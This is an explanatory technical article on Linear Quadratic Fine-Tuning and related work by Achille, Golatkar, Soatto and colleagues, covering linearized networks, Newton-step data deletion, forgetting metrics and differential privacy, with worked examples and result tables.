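# Linear Quadratic Fine-Tuning (LQF) and its use in data forgetting and differential privacy

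## Why is it hard to remove one person's data from a trained network?

Linear Quadratic Fine-Tuning (LQF) adapts a trained neural network to a new task by training a linear approximation of the network instead of the network itself. *LQF* (Achille, Golatkar and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method for image classification. The same group has also worked on two related problems, deleting training data from trained models and training models under a formal privacy guarantee. In both, a model that is linear in its weights is far easier to analyse than an ordinary network.

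Stefano Soatto co-wrote all of these papers. Princeton University introduced him at a talk in February 2026 as a vice president at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and professor of computer science at UCLA. Alessandro Achille and Aditya Golatkar are recurring co-authors.

An operator may have to remove data from a model because of errors in collecting it, intellectual property, privacy, bias, or the expiry of a licence that covers a whole dataset (Achille, Kearns and colleagues, *AI Model Disgorgement*, 2023). The paper uses "disgorgement" to mean removing the data together with its effects on the model. Deleting the files removes only the data, because the model's weights stay the same. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), from a different group, lists disgorgement and unlearning among the proposed remedies for copyrighted or inappropriate material that nobody caught before training.

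The obvious way to remove one person's data is to retrain the network from scratch on the rest, but Achille and colleagues consider it unworkably expensive to retrain models with hundreds of billions of weights after every request. Two training runs on the same data can also produce models that behave differently enough to break the software built around them. Sometimes the operator no longer has the remaining data.

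Another option is to split the data into separate portions ("shards") before training and train a small model on each. A deletion request then requires retraining only one small model, and the removal is exact. In one set of image classification tests that Achille and colleagues reproduce, sharding cut the computation for a request to as little as 0.3% of full retraining. But accuracy fell, because models trained on small portions of the data are weak. The work described below aims to avoid both the retraining and the loss of accuracy by editing the weights of a single model.

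### How one sample spreads through the weights

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. An image classifier may have tens of millions of them. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels. Gradient descent computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight (the gradient), moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same with a small random batch of samples at each step. Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further on a new, usually smaller, dataset. Typically an engineer starts from weights trained on a large collection such as ImageNet and runs SGD on the images for the task at hand.

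One person's data is hard to remove from a trained network because its effect on the weights mixes with the effects of everyone else's. If a photograph enters the batch at step 40, it changes the weights slightly, and SGD then computes every later gradient, including those of other people's photographs, at slightly different weights. Because the loss of a deep network is non-convex, a small early change can also send training toward a different minimum. Achille, Golatkar and colleagues point out that even in fine-tuning, small changes to the training set can lead to vastly different results. Many different weight settings also produce the same outputs, and the setting on which training happens to stop can itself carry information about the data. Influence functions, a standard tool for estimating a sample's effect without retraining, rely on a local approximation of the loss that becomes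 unreliable for large deep networks.

A strongly convex loss behaves much better. Its surface curves upward in every direction and has exactly one minimum, which gradient descent reaches from any starting point if the step size is suitable. If the loss is also quadratic, the curvature is the same everywhere. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes this curvature, is then constant, and one step leads from any weights w straight to the minimum:

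w → w − H⁻¹g

Newton's step updates the weights w to w − H⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of the loss at w and H is the Hessian. To delete samples, the operator computes g and H on the retained samples only. If the loss is quadratic, one step then gives the weights that retraining on those samples would have produced.

A model with a single weight w shows why this works. Suppose its loss is half the sum of the squared distances from w to the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 12. The minimum is their mean, 6. If the 12 is deleted, the three remaining numbers give a gradient of 4 + 2 + 0 = 6 and a curvature of 3 at w = 6. The step is therefore 6/3 = 2, and the new weight is 4, which is the mean of 2, 4 and 6. The calculation doesn't use the training history. The gradient of 6 is also the deleted sample's gradient (6 − 12 = −6) with the sign reversed, because all the gradients sum to zero at the old minimum.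 An operator who has stored the Hessian can therefore compute the step using only that and the deleted samples.

For a convex loss that is not quadratic, the same step only approximates the right answer. *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks* (Golatkar, Achille and colleagues, 2020) notes that the error is bounded under some further conditions, and that adding a little random noise to the weights can hide the information the error would leak. Deep networks lack this guarantee because their loss is not convex in the weights.

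### What counts as forgetting

The group set out its definition in a paper presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2020. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, count data as forgotten when the altered weights are indistinguishable from weights that come from training without it. Since SGD is random, the comparison is between two distributions of weights, and perfect forgetting means that

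KL( P(S(w) | all data) ‖ P(S₀(w) | retained data) ) = 0

S is the procedure that alters the weights, which the group calls scrubbing. S₀ is some procedure that does not use the forgotten samples. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are and equals zero only when they are identical. Overwriting every weight with zero would meet the condition but make the network useless, so the group minimizes the loss on the retained data plus a multiple of the divergence. The size of the multiple determines how much accuracy to give up for more thorough forgetting.

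A network that has forgotten a picture may well still classify it correctly. When Golatkar and colleagues retrained a small network without 100 images from one class of CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, the new network misclassified 19.3% of those images. A network scrubbed of the same images should therefore have an error near 19.3% on them, and an error of 100% would reveal that they had been scrubbed.

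Comparing the full distributions of scrubbed and retrained models is infeasible for a large network, so researchers use tests called readout functions. Each test computes a quantity from the scrubbed model and compares it with the same quantity from a model retrained without the forgotten samples. The simplest quantity is the error on the forgotten samples. Another is relearn time, the number of passes through the data that the model needs to fit those samples again. A model that relearns them very quickly probably never forgot them. A third test is a membership attack, which tries to guess from the model's confidence whether a given sample was in the training set.

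Several tests are needed because they can disagree. Golatkar and colleagues tried to remove an entire class in two ways: fine-tuning with random labels on that class, and changing the weights to increase the loss on it. Both methods produced networks with error fairly close to the retrained network's, but those networks relearned the class quickly. Random labels also made the model's confidence on the forgotten images so abnormal that the images stood out more than before, which the researchers call a Streisand effect. Passing such tests is only evidence that the known attacks fail, so the group also computes an upper bound on the information about the deleted samples that any attack could extract from the weights.

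Differential privacy (DP) limits in advance how much any one sample can change the result of training, usually by adding noise during training. In principle, a later request to delete one sample then requires no action. Two parameters, ε and δ, set the limit. Achille and colleagues explain this limit using an observer who knows two datasets that differ in one sample and tries to tell from the model which of them produced it. If the observer accepts a false alarm rate of α, the chance of a correct detection is at most e^ε·α + δ. With α at 5% and δ negligible, that maximum is about 5.5% for ε = 0.1, 14% for ε = 1 and 37% for ε = 2.

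Forgetting is a weaker requirement than differential privacy (DP). It concerns only the samples that someone has asked to remove, and the network can be corrected after ordinary training, whereas DP must protect every sample from the start. Protecting every sample usually lowers accuracy, most of all on rare examples and under-represented groups, where a few samples matter a great deal. The DP guarantee also weakens when one person contributes many samples. If ε is 1 for a single photograph, it is 10 for ten photographs of the same person, and δ grows as well.

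### Two attempts on ordinary networks

*Eternal Sunshine* begins with the case where the loss is quadratic and training follows the slope in infinitely small steps. An exact formula then turns the weights trained on all the data into the weights that training on the retained data would have reached from the same random start. Once training has converged, the formula reduces to the Newton step above. Neither assumption holds for real networks, so Golatkar and colleagues add random noise to mask the resulting error. They add more noise in directions where the loss on the retained data curves little and less where it curves sharply, so that the noise destroys as little useful information as possible.

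On a toy problem with two-dimensional data this worked almost perfectly, leaving less than one nat (about 1.4 bits) of information about the deleted cluster. In a deep network the Hessian is too large to compute. The diagonal of a related matrix, the Fisher information matrix, was used instead, but it proved too crude for the Newton step. The deep-network experiments therefore dropped that step and only added noise, which can work only if the original weights are already close to the retrained ones. Pre-training helps keep them close, since both training runs start from the same weights and have less time to diverge.

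The results for the 100 CIFAR-10 images show what the noise cost. All figures are error rates, averaged over three runs.

| Network | Forgotten images | Retained images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.4% |
| Retrained without the 100 (the target) | 19.3% | 0.0% | 14.6% |
| Fine-tuned on the retained images | 0.0% | 0.0% | 13.5% |
| Scrubbed with Fisher noise | 23.3% | 8.0% | 19.8% |

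Further fine-tuning on the retained images left the network's confidence on the deleted images unchanged. Adding noise brought the error on the deleted images close to its target, but it also raised the test error by five percentage points and worsened the network's fit to the retained images. The upper bound on the remaining information was roughly 33,000 nats. The true leak may be far smaller, but a bound that large gives little assurance to the person who requested the deletion.

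The next paper, *Forgetting Outside the Box* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, ECCV 2020), argued that the noise had to be so large because the original and retrained weights lie too far apart, and that the missing step should be restored by first moving the weights towards the retrained ones. The Hessian gives poor directions for this move. When a network has more weights than training samples, the Hessian of the unregularized loss is flat in a huge number of directions and cannot be used to predict where along them training will stop.

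The direction in which to move the weights comes from neural tangent kernel theory, according to which very wide networks train almost like their linear approximations. The networks in the paper are of ordinary width, but fine-tuning changes their weights so little that a linear approximation may still work. For a linear model with a squared loss, a closed formula gives the final weights. The method computes these weights with and without the samples to forget, then shifts the network's weights by the difference. In effect, it takes the gradients of the forgotten samples, removes every component that the retained samples could also account for, and moves the weights along a weighted sum of what remains. It then adds noise, but much less than before.

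This did better on every readout in the paper, and the membership attack succeeded about as often as it did against a retrained network. The paper also gives a bound for an attacker who can query the model but can't see its weights. This bound is orders of magnitude smaller than the one for an attacker who has the weights, though queries that use the forgotten images leak more than others.

The main experiments used 500 training images, of which the method had to forget 25. The linear approximation changed the weights in roughly the right direction but by less than SGD does, so the method had to rescale the change with a geometric correction. Memory was the larger obstacle. The method needs a matrix with one row and one column for every pairing of a retained sample with a class. With 475 retained images and five classes, the matrix has about 5.6 million entries. For the full training set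 of CIFAR-10, a small dataset with 50,000 training images in ten classes, it would have 250 billion entries and take up a terabyte at four bytes each. The paper described the method as "not yet scalable to production level."

By the end of 2020, the group's *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting* had described both earlier papers as initial results on small problems, with a linear approximation of the training path that was still too inaccurate to remove all the information. The group now trained a linearized network from the start, instead of training a non-linear network and approximating it when a deletion request arrived. The quadratic formula then applies directly to the model people use. The Hessian is still too large to store, so the deletion step needs a method that avoids storing it. Linearized networks had also been poor classifiers, doing only marginally better on large image tasks than a linear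 classifier trained on fixed features. LQF was the group's attempt to make them more accurate.

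## Can a linearized network match ordinary fine-tuning?

A linearized network can match ordinary fine-tuning on tasks similar to its pre-training, but it does much worse on dissimilar ones. Achille and colleagues tested LQF on ten image datasets. On five, it beat ordinary non-linear fine-tuning (NLFT) or came within half a percentage point of it. Its worst result was on photographs of car models, where it made almost three times as many errors as NLFT.

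### The linear approximation

Let f_w(x) be the output of a network with weights w on an image x, and let w₀ be the pre-trained weights. The linearized network is the first-order Taylor expansion around w₀:

f_lin(x) = f_w₀(x) + ∇f_w₀(x) · (w − w₀)

The first term is the output of the pre-trained network. The gradient ∇f_w₀(x) describes how that output responds to a small change in each weight. Training changes only w − w₀, and the gradient stays fixed, so the output is linear in the weights, though still highly non-linear in the image.

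For example, a network with two weights might output w₂ · ReLU(w₁x), where ReLU is a common activation function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. With w₁ = 2, w₂ = 3 and x = 1, the output is 6. If training raises w₁ by 0.1 and w₂ by 0.2, the network's output becomes 2.1 × 3.2 = 6.72, while the linearized output is 6 + 3 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.2 = 6.7. The missing 0.02 is the product of the two changes. The approximation leaves out all such products, so it gets worse as the weights move further from w₀.

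Computing the gradient for every image would be very expensive, since it has an entry for each weight and each class. Mu, Liang and Li (2020), in *Gradients as Features for Deep Representation Learning*, found a way around this. Training needs only the product of the gradient with the weight change, known as the Jacobian-vector product (JVP). This is the rate at which the output changes as the weights start to move from w₀ towards w, and one modified forward pass computes it. Each layer passes on its usual output z together with a rate of change ż. For a layer with weights W, bias b and changes ΔW and Δb, the rules are:

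z_out = Wz + b

ż_out = ΔW z + Δb + Wż

The terms ΔW z + Δb give the effect of changing this layer's weights, and Wż carries forward the effect of changes in earlier layers. At a ReLU, ż passes through where the input is positive and becomes zero elsewhere. The computation takes about twice as many linear operations as ordinary fine-tuning and needs memory for a second copy of the weights being trained.

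Mu and colleagues' method, usually abbreviated GaF, linearized only the top layers of a network, and its success depended on the pre-training. When they trained an ImageNet pre-trained network to recognize objects in COCO images, GaF reached a mean average precision of 66.5, against 63.4 for ordinary fine-tuning of the same layers. When they started instead from a network pre-trained to solve jigsaw puzzles of images, GaF scored 45.6 and fine-tuning 52.7. Mu and colleagues attributed the difference to how much the pre-training task and the new task have in common.

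With a squared-error loss and a penalty on the distance from w₀, training a linearized network is ridge regression with the gradients as input features. The solution has a closed form:

w* − w₀ = (JᵀJ + λI)⁻¹ Jᵀ (Y − f₀)

For N images, C classes and D weights, J is the NC × D matrix of gradients at w₀, and Y − f₀ is a column of NC differences between the targets and the pre-trained outputs. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and I is the D × D identity matrix. Any positive λ makes the loss strongly convex. (The formula printed in *LQF* has inconsistent transposes, so its dimensions do not match. The derivation in the appendix has them in the right order.)

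No one can evaluate this formula directly for a large network, because with 25 million weights, JᵀJ would have 625 trillion entries. LQF therefore still trains with SGD, and much of the method is designed to get SGD close to the minimum in a reasonable time.

### What LQF changes

Achille and colleagues worked with ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier pre-trained on ImageNet. They changed the loss, the optimizer and the activation function. All three changes were already known, and each brings only a limited improvement in ordinary training.

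Classifiers are usually trained with the cross-entropy loss, which turns the network's scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. Normalization layers keep these scores bounded in an ordinary network, but a linearized network's scores include a sum over tens of millions of weights, which can easily grow large. The softmax then saturates, meaning it gives one class nearly all the probability and barely responds to further changes in the scores. Training became unstable, and Achille and colleagues observed that effectively only the last layer was learning. LQF instead uses squared error, with a target score of 15 for the correct class and 0 for all others. Squared error doesn't saturate, and it makes the loss quadratic in the weights.

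The optimizer had to change because the curvature of a quadratic loss is fixed. Along a direction with curvature h, each gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηh, on average. The steepest direction limits the learning rate, so progress along flat directions is slow. The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest is the condition number. Achille and colleagues measured a condition number of 1,482 at the start of ordinary non-linear training and 180 at the end, when the network had moved to a better-conditioned region. A linearized network can't make this move because pre-training has already determined its curvature. With a learning rate that removes the error in the steepest direction in one step, halving the error in the flattest direction takes about 1,000 steps at a condition number of 1,482 and about 125 at 180.

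LQF therefore multiplies each gradient by an approximate inverse of the Hessian, computed with K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which evens out the progress in different directions. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of the Hessian has a trillion entries. K-FAC replaces the block with two matrices of a million entries each, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. In ordinary training the curvature changes, so these matrices need regular updates, but LQF computes them only once.

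The activation function matters because a linearized network uses only the gradients at w₀. In the two-weight example, an image with x = −1 gives the ReLU a negative input, so its output and both gradients are zero. During ordinary training, changes elsewhere in a network can make such an input positive again. In a linearized network, the gradient for that image stays zero throughout training, and a filter that is inactive on every image never learns. LQF therefore uses Leaky-ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. To get a starting network, Achille and colleagues took one pre-trained with ReLU, switched its activations to Leaky-ReLU and trained it for one more pass through ImageNet.

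They then removed each change in turn. Going back to cross-entropy raised the error most, followed by dropping K-FAC. Removing Leaky-ReLU made the smallest difference, though Achille and colleagues add in the CVPR version that it matters more without K-FAC. The K-FAC result is a little surprising, because SGD should eventually reach the same minimum without it, but in practice the problem is so badly conditioned that SGD doesn't get there.

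LQF can also be trained without K-FAC. The *Supplementary Material for LQF* tests Adam, a popular optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. On the indoor scenes of MIT-67, LQF had an error of 20.4% with Adam and 20.7% with K-FAC. On Stanford Cars, the errors were 24.0% and 27.1%, though the search over training settings was somewhat larger for Adam on both datasets. K-FAC still has the advantage of supplying an approximate inverse Hessian, which the group's formula for the effect of leaving out one training sample requires.

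### Results on ResNet-50

Achille and colleagues published the method at CVPR in 2021 with the same test errors as in the preprint. The median increase in error over NLFT was 12% for LQF, 47% for GaF and 71% for last-layer training, which fits only a linear classifier on fixed features. Those are relative increases. The absolute test errors, in percent, were:

| Dataset | NLFT | LQF | GaF | Last layer |
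|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 14.1 | 14.5 | 15.4 | 15.7 |
| Chest X-Ray | 4.6 | 7.1 | 9.5 | 11.2 |
| Malaria Cells | 3.2 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| MIT-67 (indoor scenes) | 20.5 | 20.7 | 23.1 | 24.3 |
| Oxford Pets | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.4 | 7.7 |
| Stanford Dogs | 13.8 | 12.4 | 10.5 | 9.9 |
| Oxford Flowers | 7.1 | 7.1 | 13.3 | 13.6 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 19.6 | 24.0 | 28.4 | 29.2 |
| Aircrafts | 14.5 | 34.5 | 48.4 | 54.2 |
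| Stanford Cars | 9.6 | 27.1 | 39.4 | 47.3 |

On objects, indoor scenes and pets, which are all close to what ImageNet contains, LQF nearly matches NLFT. On aircraft and cars, it closes about half of the gap between last-layer training and NLFT, but still makes more than twice as many errors as NLFT. A first-order approximation should do worse on distant tasks, since they require larger changes to the weights. LQF also falls short on the medical datasets, though less obviously. On chest X-rays, its error rate is 7.1%, compared with 4.6% for NLFT, which is a small absolute difference but about 50% more errors.

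Stanford Dogs is the only dataset where LQF clearly beats NLFT, and it is poor evidence for linearization. Its photographs come from ImageNet, so the pre-trained network has already learned these breeds, and methods that change the network less do better. Last-layer training, which changes the network least, beats both LQF and NLFT.

NLFT might also perform better with more tuning. For each method, Achille and colleagues tried two learning rates a factor of ten apart, two weight decays (the strength of the penalty on the weights) and a few ways of cropping the images, then reported the best result. In a separate experiment with a wider search on six of the datasets, they found that the best effective learning rate for NLFT varies by orders of magnitude between tasks, so trying only two could easily miss it. For LQF, one setting was nearly optimal on every task. This saves a lot of tuning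 in practice, but it also means that the small search favours LQF in the table.

LQF has a more convincing advantage when data is scarce. With only a few training images per class, it beat NLFT on average, with aircraft as the exception. Achille and colleagues attribute this to LQF's unique minimum, which leaves less room for memorizing accidental features of a few images. The loss function probably explains part of the gain too, since NLFT used cross-entropy in this comparison and the supplement shows that ordinary networks also do better with squared error when they have few samples.

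The unique minimum also helps when data arrives gradually. Achille and colleagues split the training images of MIT-67 into 30 batches of 178 and continued training after each one arrived. NLFT performed substantially worse in the end than a network retrained from scratch at every step, while LQF stayed close to the retrained network's performance. In this experiment, the choice of loss, optimizer and activation mattered much less than the convexity of the problem.

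They also found that bilinear pooling reduces LQF's error on distant tasks, though it closes the gap with NLFT only on birds, not on aircraft or cars. ResNet-50 normally averages each feature over the image before the final classifier. Bilinear pooling replaces these averages with the square root of the features' covariance matrix, which records which features occur together. With this change, LQF's error fell from 24.0% to 17.1% on birds, from 34.5% to 29.2% on aircraft and from 27.1% to 16.3% on cars. NLFT with the same pooling had errors of 17.0%, 15.4% and 9.1%.

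### Transformers

LQF was built for convolutional networks, and image classification has since moved largely to transformers. In *Tangent Transformers for Composition, Privacy and Removal*, Liu, Golatkar and Soatto (2023) extended linearization to transformers with a procedure they call Tangent Attention Fine-Tuning (TAFT).

The new part is the attention layer, which lets each patch of an image draw on information from the others. The layer computes three matrices from its input: queries Q, keys K and values V. The products of queries and keys give scores S = QKᵀ, a softmax turns each row of scores into weights Φ that sum to one, and the output is ΦV. Writing a dot for the rate of change, as before, the product rule gives:

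rate of change of the output = Φ̇V + ΦV̇

Ṡ = Q̇Kᵀ + QK̇ᵀ

Φ̇ᵢⱼ = Φᵢⱼ (Ṡᵢⱼ − Σₖ ΦᵢₖṠᵢₖ)

The last line is the derivative of the softmax. Patch i's attention weight on patch j increases if the score of j rises faster than the weighted average of all scores. Q̇, K̇ and V̇ each combine the changes to the layer's weights with the rate of change from the layer below. Everything else comes from the ordinary forward pass, so the layer needs only some extra matrix products. Liu and colleagues estimate that inference requires up to twice as much computation as in the original model, though in their timing with single images it took three times as long (0.065 seconds against 0.021).

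TAFT keeps LQF's squared error with enlarged targets, but it uses Adam and keeps the transformer's own activation function. Accuracy fell by nine percentage points on average with ordinary squared error, which lacks the rescaling, but by only 1.5 with cross-entropy. The enlarged targets seem to matter more here than the squared error itself.

Liu and colleagues tested ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet. When they trained its last seven attention blocks, the average accuracy over seven datasets was 84.5% for TAFT and 85.5% for NLFT. TAFT did better than NLFT on the five datasets closest to ImageNet, but worse on aircraft (60.5% against 77.7%) and cars (71.3% against 75.6%).

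The gap between the two methods is larger than the averages show. On those same five datasets, NLFT of seven blocks did worse than training the last layer alone, which suggests overfitting or poor tuning. Liu and colleagues used no data augmentation (random crops and similar variations of the training images) and tried only two learning rates. They also trained just the last attention block with each method, and NLFT then did much better on the five nearby datasets. With the better of each method's two results on each dataset, TAFT averages 84.9% and NLFT 87.3%. TAFT also had the extra option of resetting the last attention block to random weights before linearizing, which raised its average accuracy by 1.5 points.

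A better starting network helps a linearized model far more than any of these details. On MIT-67, a linearized ViT-L/16 reached 89.3%, ten points more than a linearized ResNet-50. The kind of pre-training also matters. The transformer reached 75.4% when it had learned only to fill in missing parts of images, and 91.8% when its pre-training had included matching images with captions.

### Is ordinary fine-tuning already linear?

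Some researchers use linearization to explain what ordinary fine-tuning does, without deploying a linearized model. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty on the distance from the pre-trained weights and prove that the trained weights then stay close to them:

‖w_t − w₀‖ ≤ c · (1 − e^(−λt)) / λ

Here t is the training time, λ the strength of the penalty, and c a constant that depends on the initial error and on how sharply the network responds to its weights. Without the penalty the bound grows in proportion to t, but with it the distance never exceeds c/λ. A second bound, on the difference between the outputs of the fine-tuned network and its linearized version, still grows with training time. Both proofs assume squared error and plain gradient descent, while the experiments use cross-entropy and a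 variant of Adam.

The experiments fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, which is small by current standards. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices in place of the full weights. On a test of whether sentences are grammatical, a penalty of λ = 10 reduced the divergence between the two models' predictions from 0.21 to 0.14 and left accuracy at about 80%. At λ = 50 the divergence fell to 0.11, but accuracy dropped to 75%. On movie-review sentiment, small penalties slightly increased the divergence, and only λ = 2 or more brought it below the value without a penalty.

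Rahimi Afzal and colleagues then used the linear theory to forecast results before training. They computed a condition number from the gradients of just 32 samples, and tasks with a lower condition number generally reached higher accuracy. The forecast was less reliable for choosing which layers to train on a given task. All the accuracies were measured on the fine-tuned model, so they don't show how well a linearized language model would perform if deployed.

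A linearized network can come close to ordinary fine-tuning even when ordinary fine-tuning is not itself linear. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) found this in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They fine-tuned CLIP in the ordinary way on eight tasks and put the resulting weights into its linear approximation. Accuracy was much lower, so ordinary fine-tuning had not been linear. But when they trained the linearized model directly, they got different weights, and its accuracy came very close to that of ordinary fine-tuning on most of the tasks.

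They wanted to combine models by adding up the weight changes from separate tasks. Linearized models did this better than ordinarily fine-tuned ones, averaging 88.5% accuracy against 85.1% with the largest CLIP model they tested. Combining models this way has become a main use of linearization. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) names LQF among the earlier work on linearized fine-tuning.

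A Newton step can delete data exactly only if the operator deploys the linearized model itself, rather than a non-linear network that stays near its linear approximation.

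## How does a quadratic loss make training data removable?

The Newton step described earlier is exact for a quadratic loss because of how the gradient changes with the weights. Let g_r be the gradient and H_r the Hessian of the loss on the retained samples, both at the current weights w. At any other weights w′, the gradient on those samples is

g_r + H_r (w′ − w)

For most losses this is an approximation that holds only near w, but with constant curvature it is exact at any distance. The gradient is zero at the minimum, and solving for w′ gives the removal step:

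w′ = w − H_r⁻¹ g_r

Take a linearized network with one weight and three training samples. Its outputs have derivatives 1, 2 and 1 with respect to the weight, the targets are 1, 2 and 4 after subtracting the pre-trained outputs, and the penalty is 1. If w is the change from the pre-trained weight, the loss is

½(1 − w)² + ½(2 − 2w)² + ½(4 − w)² + ½w²

The curvature is 1 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 7, and the minimum is at 9/7. Deleting the third sample reduces the curvature to 6, and the gradient of the remaining loss at 9/7 is 6 × 9/7 − 5 = 19/7. Dividing this gradient by the new curvature gives a step of 19/42, so the new weight is 9/7 − 19/42 = 5/6. Retraining on the first two samples also gives 5/6.

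The gradient of 19/7 is again the deleted sample's gradient with the sign reversed: the model's error on that sample, 4 − 9/7, times its derivative of 1. Achille and colleagues use this relationship in LQF's formula for leaving out one training sample:

w₋ᵢ = w* − H₋ᵢ⁻¹ gᵢᵀ eᵢ

Here w* is the minimum on all the data, gᵢ holds the derivatives for sample i, eᵢ is its target minus its prediction (divided by the number of samples, because the loss is an average), and H₋ᵢ is the Hessian without it. (The formula in the main text of *LQF* has a plus sign, but the example above and the paper's own formula for the change in predictions both require a minus.)

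Achille and colleagues used the formula to estimate how much each training image affects the predictions on other images. On Oxford Flowers, near-duplicates had little influence, and leaving out the most influential images reduced accuracy faster than leaving out the least influential ones. They mentioned machine unlearning only as a future use.

The leave-one-out formula assumes that training has fully converged. If SGD stopped early, the deleted sample's gradient does not give the right step. Computing g_r on the retained samples avoids this problem but requires a pass through the data.

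### Mixed-Linear Forgetting

Golatkar and colleagues built a deletion method on the removal step, called Mixed-Linear Forgetting (ML-Forgetting), in a companion paper posted the same month as LQF. The operator must divide the training data in advance into core data, which nobody will ask to remove, and user data, which may have to go. Core data could be ImageNet or a freely available collection of images for the task. The model has separate weights for each:

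f(x) = f_c(x) + ∇f_c(x) · u

The operator first trains the core weights c on the core data with ordinary non-linear training and cross-entropy. The operator then linearizes the network around c and trains the user weights u, which start at zero, with squared error and a penalty μ on their size. This makes the loss quadratic in u. Everything the model has learned from the user data is in u, so setting u to zero deletes all the user data exactly and at once. The remaining network can then perform the task only as well as its training on the core data allows.

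Deleting only some of the user data takes a removal step, and H_r is too large to store, let alone invert. Golatkar and colleagues instead look for the vector v that minimizes an auxiliary loss:

½ vᵀH_r v − g_rᵀ v

The gradient of this loss is H_r v − g_r, which is zero exactly when v = H_r⁻¹ g_r, the step to subtract. In the one-weight example, the auxiliary loss is 3v² − (19/7)v, which is minimized at v = 19/42. The Hessian appears only in the product vᵀH_r v, which is the average of ‖∇f_c(x) · v‖² over the retained images plus μ‖v‖². Each ∇f_c(x) · v is a Jacobian-vector product, so SGD can find v without forming H_r.

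ML-Forgetting computes g_r once on all the retained data and uses random batches only for the curvature. If it used batches for both, this would amount to fine-tuning the model on the retained data. Fine-tuning did nothing to remove the deleted images from the ordinary network in *Eternal Sunshine*, but it works with a strongly convex loss, which has only one minimum. Golatkar and colleagues got a lower test error and less remaining information in the same number of steps by computing g_r in full.

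SGD stops slightly short of the minimum, so the last step adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each user weight to mask the remaining error.

The method takes linearization, squared error and Leaky-ReLU from LQF, but Golatkar and colleagues left out K-FAC to keep the analysis simple. The method linearizes only the final layers of ResNet-50.

### The deletion experiments

On six image datasets, Golatkar and colleagues deleted a random 10% of the training data in ten successive requests of 1% each. They report that each request needed two to three passes through the data, compared with 50 to retrain the linear model, which makes deletion 16 to 25 times faster. Their appendix lists four passes for the indoor scenes, birds and aircraft datasets, which would make deletion about 12 times faster.

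The resulting models came close to retrained ones on all the readouts, including the distance between the two models' output probabilities. Models scrubbed with the Fisher noise of *Eternal Sunshine* did not come close, especially in relearn time. ML-Forgetting also did better than Fisher noise at deleting an entire class.

Golatkar and colleagues tested accuracy and deletion on different models. With weight decay set to 0.00001, the linear model's errors were comparable to those of ordinary fine-tuning. For the deletion experiments, they raised weight decay to 0.0005 or 0.001. Stronger weight decay limits how far the minimum can move when samples are removed, and it helps SGD converge, but they found that too much of it lowers accuracy.

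For birds and aircraft, the core also included a random 30% of the training data, so that non-linear training could learn part of the task before linearization. On aircraft, this improved both accuracy and forgetting compared with a core of ImageNet alone. It also avoids LQF's weakness on tasks far from ImageNet. An operator who copied this set-up would need permanent rights to almost a third of the task's images, because deleting any of them would mean retraining the core.

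### How much information remains

Golatkar and colleagues prove an upper bound on the information about the deleted data that remains in the weights after a series of requests:

I ≤ [ γ^τ c₀ (c₁r²/σ² + d) + c₂/(Bσ²) ] / [ 1 − (1 + a)γ^τ ], with γ = 1 − (μ/β)²

Here τ is the number of SGD steps per request, B the batch size, r the fraction of the data in each request, d the number of user weights, and β the largest curvature that any one sample's loss can have. The remaining letters are positive constants. Smaller requests and more noise both lower the bound, though more noise also reduces accuracy somewhat. More steps lower the bound only up to a point, because SGD with a fixed learning rate keeps fluctuating around the minimum. This fluctuation contributes the term c₂/(Bσ²), which shrinks only with larger batches or more noise.

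The term in d arises because each request adds noise to all d weights, which the next removal has to undo on the way to the new minimum. Adding more noise does not reduce this term, so reducing it takes more steps. Suppose d is 10 million and μ/β is 0.01, so that γ is 0.9999. Then γ^τ·d falls to 1 only after about 160,000 steps. Three passes through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, in batches of 64, take about 2,300 steps and would reduce the term by only a fifth. The actual ratio is probably smaller than 0.01, since with the penalty of 0.0005 used on CIFAR-10, a ratio of 0.01 would require β to be just 0.05. A smaller ratio would require even more steps, because their number grows with the square of β/μ.

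The theorem thus indicates which settings help, but it gives no useful figure for how much information is left. It also assumes a constant learning rate and no momentum, while the experiments used heavy momentum and halved the learning rate after every pass.

Golatkar and colleagues plot the "remaining information" for their models, and it falls with more noise and more passes. They do not explain how they computed it. Their proof shows that the information is at most the expected squared distance between the scrubbed weights (before noise) and the retrained weights, divided by σ², so the plots may show a measured version of that ratio. If so, part of the drop from adding noise comes simply from dividing by a larger σ². An operator would also have to retrain the model to measure the distance, which the method is meant to avoid.

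The bound is an average over training runs and over the choice of samples to delete. One person's unusual photograph could leave far more information behind than the average, and only a worst-case limit, such as the one differential privacy gives, would cover that person. The removal step is also exact only in the sense that it matches retraining the linear model on the same core weights without the deleted samples. It does not reproduce what an ordinary network would have learned without them.

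### Subtracting shards

Linearity also allows deletion without a Hessian or noise. If several networks are linearized around the same pre-trained weights, averaging their weight changes gives exactly the same outputs as averaging their predictions. Liu and colleagues split a dataset into shards, trained a Tangent Transformer on each, and averaged their weights into a single model. The operator can then delete a sample exactly by subtracting the weights of the model trained on its shard.

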